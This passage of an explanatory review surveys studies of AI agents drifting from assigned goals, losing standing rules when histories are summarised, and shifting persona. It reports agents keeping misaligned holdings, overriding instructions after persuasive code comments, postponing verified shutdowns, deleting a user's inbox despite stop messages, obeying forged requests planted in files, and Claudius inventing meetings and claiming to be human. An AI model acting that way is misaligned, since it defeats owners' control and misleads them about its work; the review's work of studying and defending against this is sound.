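| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

These differences between model families are based on few runs. Each stock-trading experiment used ten seeds, and the same model often recovered in one run and drifted in another. In the inherited-drift test, every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another history might produce a different ranking.

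Work on newer models supports the basic finding. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and research tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B took over a shopping history from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the small model did. Stronger models generally did worse with a weaker model's history than with their own. This gap shrank but persisted when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so inherited mistakes can't explain all of it.

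Qwen3.5-27B completed 24% of the remaining tasks when given a weaker model's raw history and 30% when given a summary of it, which was still below its score with its own history. A weak model that took over from a strong one did better with the raw history, presumably because it had good examples to imitate. An owner who upgrades the tea agent to a better model might therefore give the new model a summary, although summaries can also omit standing rules.

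Thinking before acting helped in the stock-trading tests, but it doesn't help in every setting. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied agents that couldn't reach their goal without breaking a safety rule. Models with advanced reasoning abandoned the rules faster because they constructed justifications for doing so.

### Naming the goal and keeping the old shares

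Menon and colleagues also reversed the planned change of goal. The agent had to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently noticed when they should switch. Most then followed the new goal fairly closely, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after it should have switched goals, more of them switched only partly. They spent each new quarterly budget on profitable stocks but kept the low-emission shares already in the portfolio. In a run of its own, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although the system prompt required it to reinvest its existing holdings too.

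Because the score counts old holdings, it can rise without any change in how the agent decides. Suppose an agent gets the same budget every quarter and prices stay flat. It buys green stocks for 16 quarters, then only profitable ones for 10, and never sells. 16 of its 26 quarterly purchases are then misaligned, for a score of 0.62. If the green phase lasts 32 quarters, the score is 32/42, or 0.76. Menon and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may increase drift, since most models scored worse after the 32-step phase than after the 16-step one. For agents that don't sell, part of that difference would appear even if context length had no effect.

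Still, an agent that knows its goal but leaves most of the money in the wrong place has a real fault, and other studies have found similar gaps between knowing and doing. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, on repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The model's written calculations pointed to the right option 89% of the time, but it didn't reliably choose that option. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that newer coding agents copy security flaws from the code around them, though they recognised the flaws they had introduced in 69.9% of later reviews. Instructions to follow the project's conventions widened the gap.

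*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines the problem in a small grid world. Even when an agent made a bad move, the information it needed for a good one could often be recovered from the model. Editing the model's written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, much more than editing an internal representation linked to decisiveness did. If this holds for longer tasks, what an agent writes just before acting may matter more than whether it can recite the goal.

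Among the trading agents that had drifted, the older ones often named the wrong goal when asked, but many of the newer ones named the right one. A drifted agent like Qwen's would therefore pass a test that asked "What is your goal?" Asking which shares it will sell this quarter would reveal the drift better.

### When the goal is ambiguous

Some apparent drift came from the wording of the prompt. In the original test, the strong profit prompt told the agent to use its whole quarterly budget for profit but didn't mention shares it already held. Menon and colleagues added a sentence to include earlier investments. In the inherited-drift test, GPT-5-mini had difficulty following the goal fully under the old prompt but did so consistently under the new one. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

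A reasonable reader could take "quarterly budget" to mean new money only, so GPT-5-mini's behaviour under the old prompt doesn't clearly count as a degraded mode. Qwen kept its shares even under the clearer prompt, so this ambiguity doesn't explain its behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found the same thing in a test where models had appeared to resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority.

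How closely a model follows the system prompt in a short test is a poor predictor of whether it will drift. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in many of the long tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, but readily accepted a rewritten system prompt in the other test.

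### The emergency room

To see whether the results held outside finance, Menon and colleagues had agents manage the queue in a hospital emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. Complaints, threatening news stories and reports of patients' deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. The drift score is the number of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, at most four pairs can be wrong. If the order is uninsured, insured, insured, uninsured, two pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

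Over 45 steps, most of the newer models had low drift scores, though the scores fluctuated more than in the trading test. Only standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking drifted noticeably. After taking over GPT-4o mini's drifted queue, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. These results come from only five seeds.

The researchers think recovery was easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Turnover may also have helped, because patients leave the queue as doctors see them. An inherited mistake therefore tends to disappear unless the agent repeats it, whereas a bad investment stays until someone sells it. If so, inherited drift should be worst in jobs where old decisions accumulate, such as maintaining a large program or a shop's product list.

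### Coding agents and their values

In the emergency room, the assigned goal also conflicts with something most people, and probably most models, would consider more important. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026) studies such conflicts in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In each run, the agent received 12 programming requests in random order. The harness put a file of standing instructions in the system prompt, requiring the agent to favour one value over another. In half of the experiments, comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite value, ranging from a colleague's tip to a notice about a legal investigation. A program searched the resulting code for violations.

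The researchers ran each experiment ten times on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. The table shows the results when the comments opposed the instruction.

| Standing instruction | Comments argued for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send raw user records | Privacy | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted heavily |
| Anonymise user records | More useful data | Grok drifted; the others almost never did |
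| Put test passwords in the code | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted more over time |
| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Little drift |
| Use stored login checks for speed | Security | GPT-5 mini went from 0% to 100% violations by step 9; the others rarely drifted |
| Recheck each login | Speed | Little drift |

The models usually stopped following instructions that went against privacy or security, but kept following those that protected them. Saebo and colleagues attribute this to values the models acquired in training. Grok was the exception, as in some runs it acknowledged the anonymity rule and then overrode it, citing comments about preserving data for machine learning.

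A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether violations were deliberate. It confirmed GPT-5 mini's rise to 100% in the login test. But GPT-5 mini and Grok also increasingly left out the test passwords when no comments opposed the instruction, and the judge didn't find clear intent in those cases. The agents may simply have failed to carry out the instruction.

The requests came in random order, so the rise over time probably did not come from harder tasks at the end. But the agent also saw new comments at each step, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a longer history from that of more persuasion. The strongest comments also read like new company rules. One said that auditors had found a serious violation and that raw output must stop "effective immediately". An employee who saw such a notice would be right to stop and ask which rule applied. The agents had reason to doubt their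 instructions, but they were wrong to settle the conflict themselves instead of asking.

### Is resistance to drift always good?

An agent that was told to write passwords into source code and stops doing so has drifted from its instructions, but its owner may welcome the change. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with access to the code could exploit this tendency by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

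Menon and colleagues have a different worry, about agents that never drift. They argue that deceptive agents can currently do only limited harm because they can't pursue a goal steadily over a long run. Agents that hold firmly to their goals would not have that limitation, and they might also lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from the people responsible for them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. The paper proposes making refusal the only way the agent can prevent an update, and giving it a new goal, which is to act as the old goal would recommend except that it accepts updates. This worked in simple grid worlds, where standard training produced agents that avoided correction.

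In Menon's results, though, resistance to drift and openness to correction didn't conflict. GPT-5.1 resisted drift best and also adopted the rewritten goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly at both, apparently because they followed the history instead of the system prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking noticed its rewritten goal, it said it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". This was untrue, since its earlier trades had served its previous goal, but it then sold the right shares. No agent in the test understood the change and tried to resist it, which is the case the theory is about.

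*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and gave seven models a way to verify the sender's signature. Across three sets of sessions, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7%. Some agents verified a request and carried on anyway. Kimi K3 postponed a verified shutdown because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. An agent can therefore resist correction in order to complete an ordinary task, without having self-preservation as a goal.

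Without the signature check, agents that obeyed more readily were also easier to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests to stop on one set of tasks, but it stopped for 26 of 32 false requests hidden in files and data. Claude Fable 5 stopped for only one of the false requests but ignored 23% of the genuine ones. When Claude could check signatures, it ignored almost none of the genuine requests on the same tasks. The tea shop's owner could use a similar check, so that a message telling the agent to put response times ahead of profit changes its goal only if the owner sent it.

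## Standing rules lost when the history is summarised

In most of the goal-drift tests, the agent could still read its goal when it strayed. A standing rule can also disappear from the context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her inbox. The same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction (summarising of the history), and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

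That is Yue's own diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept running commands after each of the three stop messages shown in her screenshot.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). But an agent might take "continue" as permission, so a better-controlled test would make the same request with and without compaction.

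### The same request with and without compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran such a test on seven models and nine tasks. Each session begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the agent receives a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The request includes everything the agent needs, so the agent's only reason to refuse is the rule. The agent replies with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule.

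The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

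The 30% comes from 189 of the experiment's 1,323 episodes, because the experiment also covers four other conditions. In a larger run with five of the models, the increase was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43. Chen points out that DeepSeek broke rules more often after compaction than when it had never received them, and suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal. That difference is six episodes out of 27, so it may be due to chance.

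A separate language model then judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it remained and in 38% of the 315 where the summary had dropped it. These counts include some episodes in which Chen had planted text to influence the agent or the summary. When three judges rechecked 81 episodes, the rates were 0% and 40%.

### Restoring the rule and swapping the summariser

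Because a summary can differ from the original history in many ways besides a missing rule, Chen tested the same summary with and without the rule. GLM-5.1 took the forbidden action 60% of the time without the rule and 0% of the time with it. The rate was also 0% with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations, at least at that length.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table covers the five tasks that have company-specific rules, with 15 episodes for each combination.

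| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed to follow the rule best, but it broke the rule in about half the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. Its good record came mainly from writing summaries that kept the rules. With DeepSeek's summaries, however, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure rather than the agent. Still, an owner who gives the summaries to a cheaper model may change how well the agent follows its rules.

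Shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few owners would summarise a day's work in 15 words, but even a 300-word summary can leave out a one-sentence rule.

### Company rules and trained norms

Five of Chen's tasks used rules that a company might choose for itself, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 points on average. The other four used widely shared safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. Models learn safety norms in training, but not company-specific rules such as a shop's refusal to sell to a particular reseller. The summary may drop the text of a safety norm just as often, but the agent can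 still follow the norm because compaction doesn't change the model's weights.

Where a rule sits in the context also affects whether it survives compaction. Chen gave three models the same company rules through four channels. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points when the rule had come in a user's message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. They didn't rise when it was in the system message, because the harness preserved that message and summarised the rest. In the tea shop, the 10% limit on discounts would survive the lunchtime compaction because it is in the system prompt, but the owner's Monday message about the reseller might not.

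Some harnesses drop the oldest messages instead of summarising them. One context manager in Microsoft's agent framework AutoGen does this, and DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 runs that used it.

### Repeated compaction

A long-running agent summarises its history many times, and each new summary draws on the last one. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the loss on more realistic work, in which agents spent hours rebuilding existing command-line programs. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The model was told to keep constraints in every summary, but on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two.

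About a third of the rules were left after ten compactions. Almost none would have been if every rule had the same 69% chance of surviving each compaction, which suggests that some models copy rules much more faithfully than others. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never left out all three. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73, and it left out all three in 80% of its summaries.

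Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from the files it has written, but those files don't record a request not to touch something. The agent can also continue working without such a request, so a summary written to help it continue doesn't need to include one.

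This loss is hard to see in an agent's results. Compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores of the two models with million-token contexts. A missing rule also doesn't explain every violation. In the rebuilding task, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

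### Re-inserting the rules

Chen's remedy is to store the rules outside the history and have the harness insert them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models. It adds about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

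Claude Code already reloads CLAUDE.md, the main instruction file in the project's top folder, after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files enter the context when the agent opens those files, and they are lost when compaction summarises the history. Anthropic's documentation advises users to move any rule they need to keep after compaction into CLAUDE.md.

Re-insertion works only if someone has identified the rule, and users tend to mention rules in passing. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any rule it found to a register. The register kept more than 90% of the rules, while the summaries they tested kept 17% on average. When the harness appended the register to the summary, the acting model chose the option that obeyed the rule 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%. The model had two options, so guessing would give 50%.

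Restoring a rule also doesn't correct the rest of the summary. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session from the original test, the summary had recorded a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional email. An agent with that summary and the restored rule has conflicting instructions.

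Rules sometimes need to change, which also leaves them open to forged changes. When a recent message, presented as coming from the operator, cancelled the stored rule, Chen's agents broke the rule in 17% of episodes. Labelling the rule as one that conversation couldn't override reduced this to 10%. The agent can't tell who wrote a message from its text alone, so rule changes need a separate channel or a check on the sender, like the signatures in the shutdown tests.

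A list of rules may also be too long to fit. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested harnesses with more rules than they had room for. When the harness re-inserted the active rules without checking their length, the set was incomplete in 25 of 48 cases, and the harness continued anyway. When it checked the length first, it stopped in all 25 of those cases.

### Prohibitions that fade without compaction

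An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session without compaction. At the second turn, the agent read a file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time.

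Gamage's explanation is that prohibitions need constant attention, and that the policy file gets less of it as the context grows. A requirement is easier to keep because the agent's recent replies contain examples of it. The study didn't measure attention, though, and Gamage acknowledges that its design can't rule out self-conditioning, which could produce the same decline once an agent has used bullet points.

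The contrast between prohibitions and requirements is also less general than the title suggests. Gamage reports results for individual rules at each depth for only four of the models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. In the version without extra tool descriptions, Mistral still avoided first-person words in 97% of trials at turn 25 and the word "however" in all of them. Only its compliance with the bans on bullet points and code blocks fell severely. Qwen 3.5 often broke the requirement to end each reply with a fixed code, even at turn 5. The agents had to write a post-mortem report, where bullet points are a much more natural choice than the word "however", so the strength of the temptation to break a rule may matter as much as the type of rule.

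Chen attributes violations to the deletion of rules, and Gamage attributes them to long conversations. Both can be right, because Chen's long-context control had 5,900 tokens while Gamage's sessions reached about 35,000, so the control doesn't rule out rules fading in longer contexts. The agent's owner therefore faces a trade-off, since frequent compaction keeps the context short but gives each rule more chances to be deleted. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, based on when compliance with the bullet-point ban fell below half.

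### Checking that each rule is present

These results suggest checking after each compaction that every standing rule is still in the context. The owner keeps a current list of the rules, in their original wording, outside the agent's reach, and the harness compares the context with that list. This can reveal a missing rule before the agent breaks it. In 62% of Chen's episodes with a dropped rule, the agent never broke the rule, so a monitor that detected only violations would have missed most of the losses.

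If the harness re-inserts rules word for word, the check can be an exact text comparison. Paraphrased rules are harder to check. In Chen's study, a keyword search and the language-model judge gave different results for about 17% of the episodes, and one of the three judges in the recount marked every rule as missing. A rule can also survive in a weaker form. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becoming "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", where a search for "artifacts" would still find a match. A rule can also keep its wording but become attached to the wrong object, such as a different reseller.

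The comparison should also look for additions, because summaries sometimes contain rules and approvals that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports that two small open models invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries and approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case a colleague had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Replacing such sentences with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though the reduction was smaller in a later set. Each permission in a summary should therefore match something that the owner or another authorised person said and has not withdrawn.

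A missing rule doesn't mean the agent has done anything wrong. Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 test runs, although rules were missing or damaged in some of them. But responding to an alarm takes little work, since the harness only has to put the rule back and review what the agent did while it was missing. A pass is less informative, because an agent can ignore a rule that is still in its context. All of Gamage's agents would have passed, because the policy file never left their context, but Mistral would still have kept writing bullet points.

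## Persona drift

Persona drift is a shift away from a model's default character that nobody requested. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, so it can write in the voice of almost any character. Further training then settles it on a default, usually a helpful, even-tempered assistant that describes itself as an AI. A harness can restore a lost rule because it was written down, but an agent's character is harder to restore because most of it comes from training and appears in no prompt.

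If the tea shop's owner writes in the system prompt that the agent should answer email as a gruff sea captain, gruff replies are correct, and later replies should be compared with that persona. If the agent slides back into polite assistant prose, that is a fault, but it is closer to a forgotten rule than to persona drift. If the owner gave no such instruction and the agent picks up the captain's voice from a week of letters from a retired sailor, that is persona drift, even if the sailor enjoys it.

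### Two chatbots in conversation

Early measurements of persona drift dealt with assigned roles. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to be joyful and the other to reply only in French. After the conversation, the researchers replayed each round, replacing the first copy's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and let the second copy answer. A language detector scored how French the answer was, from 0 to 1. Because the questions were asked only in replays, they didn't affect the original conversation.

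Across 200 conversations between two chatbots running LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 model, the second chatbot followed its own prompt less and less. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, so it must have picked up the behaviour from its partner's messages.

The researchers hypothesize that persona drift involves attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. In the part of a smaller Llama model that they plotted, the system prompt's share of attention dropped with each new turn. Artificially raising that share kept the chatbot closer to its prompt but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. The researchers acknowledge that attention to the prompt and adherence to it could decline together without one causing the other.

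Li and colleagues called the effect persona drift in an earlier version of their paper and later renamed it instruction drift. The later name fits better because four of their five kinds of prompt had little to do with character and asked for things like a particular language or answer format. A chatbot that lapses from French into English resembles Gamage's agents, which went back to bullet points while the instruction not to use them was still in their context.

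### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside the model. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The researchers used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), none of them reasoning before it answered, and followed the same procedure with each:

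1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A second model judged whether each answer really played the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the remaining answers. This gave one list of numbers, or vector, per role.
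4. They did the same for the model answering as itself.
5. They subtracted the average role vector from the default one.

In symbols, the Assistant Axis is

v = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors)

To place a new response on the axis, scale v to length 1, multiply its entries by the matching entries of the response's average activations h, and add up the products:

p = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 10), then p is 3 + 8 = 11. A higher p means the response is closer to the default character.

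The role vectors varied most along a direction that largely matched v, which suggests that v captures more than the average difference found between any two sets of answers. Reviewers and consultants were at one end of this direction and ghosts and bards at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. The roles lined up in nearly the same way in all three models.

Changing the activations along v also changed what the models wrote. Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen even when prompted to act as a debugger. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

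### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models under test stayed near their default when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to lower p. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept p high.

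A model can be far from its default without behaving badly. The researchers opened 2,750 conversations with a role and a harmless question, then followed each opening with harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the default, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved toward. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

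### Does the drift sustain itself?

Lu and colleagues report a result that seems to count against the idea that self-conditioning could keep an agent in a drifted state. They used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict where the model's next response would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

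The regressions didn't include the model's earlier position as a predictor, so this comparison is indirect. The two figures are at least compatible with a model that has no memory of its earlier position. Suppose the latest message explains a share R² of the position and the rest is noise. If ρ is the correlation between the effects of one message and the next, the message explains this share of the change:

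R²(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − ρR²))

With R² at 0.65 and ρ at 0.55, that comes to 10%. But a model with some memory could produce similar figures, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other, so the latest one carries information about the earlier ones. A user who has just read a drifted reply may also respond in a similar way, so that the latest message itself reflects the earlier drift.

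A better test is to remove the trigger, as in the two-copy comparison proposed for the tea agent. Here one copy would have a long emotional conversation and the other an ordinary one of the same length, before both got the same routine work. If only the latest message matters, the copies should match from the first shared task. If each reply carries over a fraction α of the previous difference, then after t tasks the remaining share is

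α^t

With α at 0.5, 3% of the difference is left after five tasks. With α at 0.98, 90% is left after five tasks and 13% after a hundred. Drift that sustains itself would level off above zero instead. A third copy, with the emotional messages in its history but its replies to them rewritten in the default voice, could show whether the agent's own words are responsible for the drift.

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first part of this test on chatbots. Some simulated users moved from small talk to painful confessions and back, while others kept to shallow topics throughout. After four turns back in small talk, most of the differences in chatbot behaviour between the two groups were smaller but still detectable. This suggests that the effect outlasts the confessions and fades gradually, though four turns are too few to rule out a small lasting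 effect. The differences also depended more on the cumulative amount of deep disclosure than on any single disclosure.

In one of Lu's conversations, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position on the axis fell far from the default. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. On a benchmark that didn't include the passport question, the three models had complied with harmful requests at most 4.5% of the time without a jailbreak. The old role was apparently still affecting Qwen's answers after its position on the axis had recovered, though this is only one conversation.

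*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that looks stronger. The researchers labelled each turn of a conversation by whether the model refused, flattered or made something up. They then added the probability that a behaviour present in one turn continued in the next to the probability that an absent behaviour stayed absent. Without any carry-over between turns, the sum is 1. It averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusal. But the researchers had put similar questions next to each other, and a model is likely to refuse two similar questions whatever it did before. The effect faded in shuffled conversations, which fits both carry-over and the similarity of neighbouring questions.

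Persona drift may work differently when two models talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, their replies moved from a common starting point to a region typical of that model, and neutral roles or new random seeds made little difference. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others did, and Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The study measured text and style, so a settled style isn't necessarily harmful. Still, a model that responds only to the latest message can get caught in a loop if another copy of it writes that message. This may be what happened among Andon Labs' vending agents, whose language grew more apocalyptic as they read each other's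 messages.

### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models near their default with a method they call activation capping. They chose a minimum position τ and, whenever a token's activations fell below it, added just enough of v to bring them back:

h ← h − v · min(p − τ, 0)

In the two-number example, p was 11. If τ is 14, the method adds 3v, which turns (5, 10) into (6.8, 12.4) and raises p to 14. If p is already above 14, the method changes nothing. In practice, the researchers had to do this at several neighbouring layers at once (eight of Qwen's 64 and sixteen of Llama's 80).

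With the best settings, harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The prompts had worked at least 65% of the time before, so a quarter or more of them would still work. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose these settings from many candidates based on results from the same tests, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new tests.

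They also replayed some disturbing conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user was convinced it had awakened an AI, and Qwen had originally replied "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. The replays kept the user's original messages, so in later turns the user was responding to replies that the capped model never gave.

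### Claudius and the blue blazer

Unlike these chatbots, the agent in the first phase of Project Vend had a job to do. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and its change of character there is the best-known example in a working agent. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, searched the web for products, set prices, talked to customers on Slack and kept notes.

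On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied in an annoyed tone and threatened to find other restocking services. Overnight it claimed it had signed the contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

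Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where the security team explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius repeated this story to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

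The change lasted overnight and persisted when people directly contradicted Claudius. Anthropic mentions no software error in its account. People noticed because the claims were absurd. If Claudius had only promised to "bring the drinks over", a customer might have waited at a desk for an hour without suspecting anything. When Claudius returned to normal, it also left notes of a meeting that never happened. A check of its persona on 2 April would have found nothing wrong, but a call to the security team would have revealed that the meeting was made up.

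Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was on Slack, but it doesn't claim this caused the episode. The steered Qwen that called itself Alex Carter also invented a human life, but Anthropic's account doesn't establish that Claudius had moved the same way along an axis of its own, because it includes no activation measurements and describes a single episode.

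### The agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could send messages on Discord, where the two were talking. It had just been through a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, and Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetition had made the model lose the persona. But the fault never appeared in 46 tests that kept Paul's description in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

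The real cause was in the harness, which sent Paul's description when a session began but not when it resumed, although it kept the conversation history. The table shows how often the agent treated Paul as somebody else in the experiments that followed.

| Before the user's message | Paul's description in the system prompt | Treated Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Present throughout | 0 of 20 |
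| Automated checks | Missing | 31 of 40 |
| Automated checks | Missing, then restored | 0 of 10 |
| A conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | Missing | 0 of 20 |

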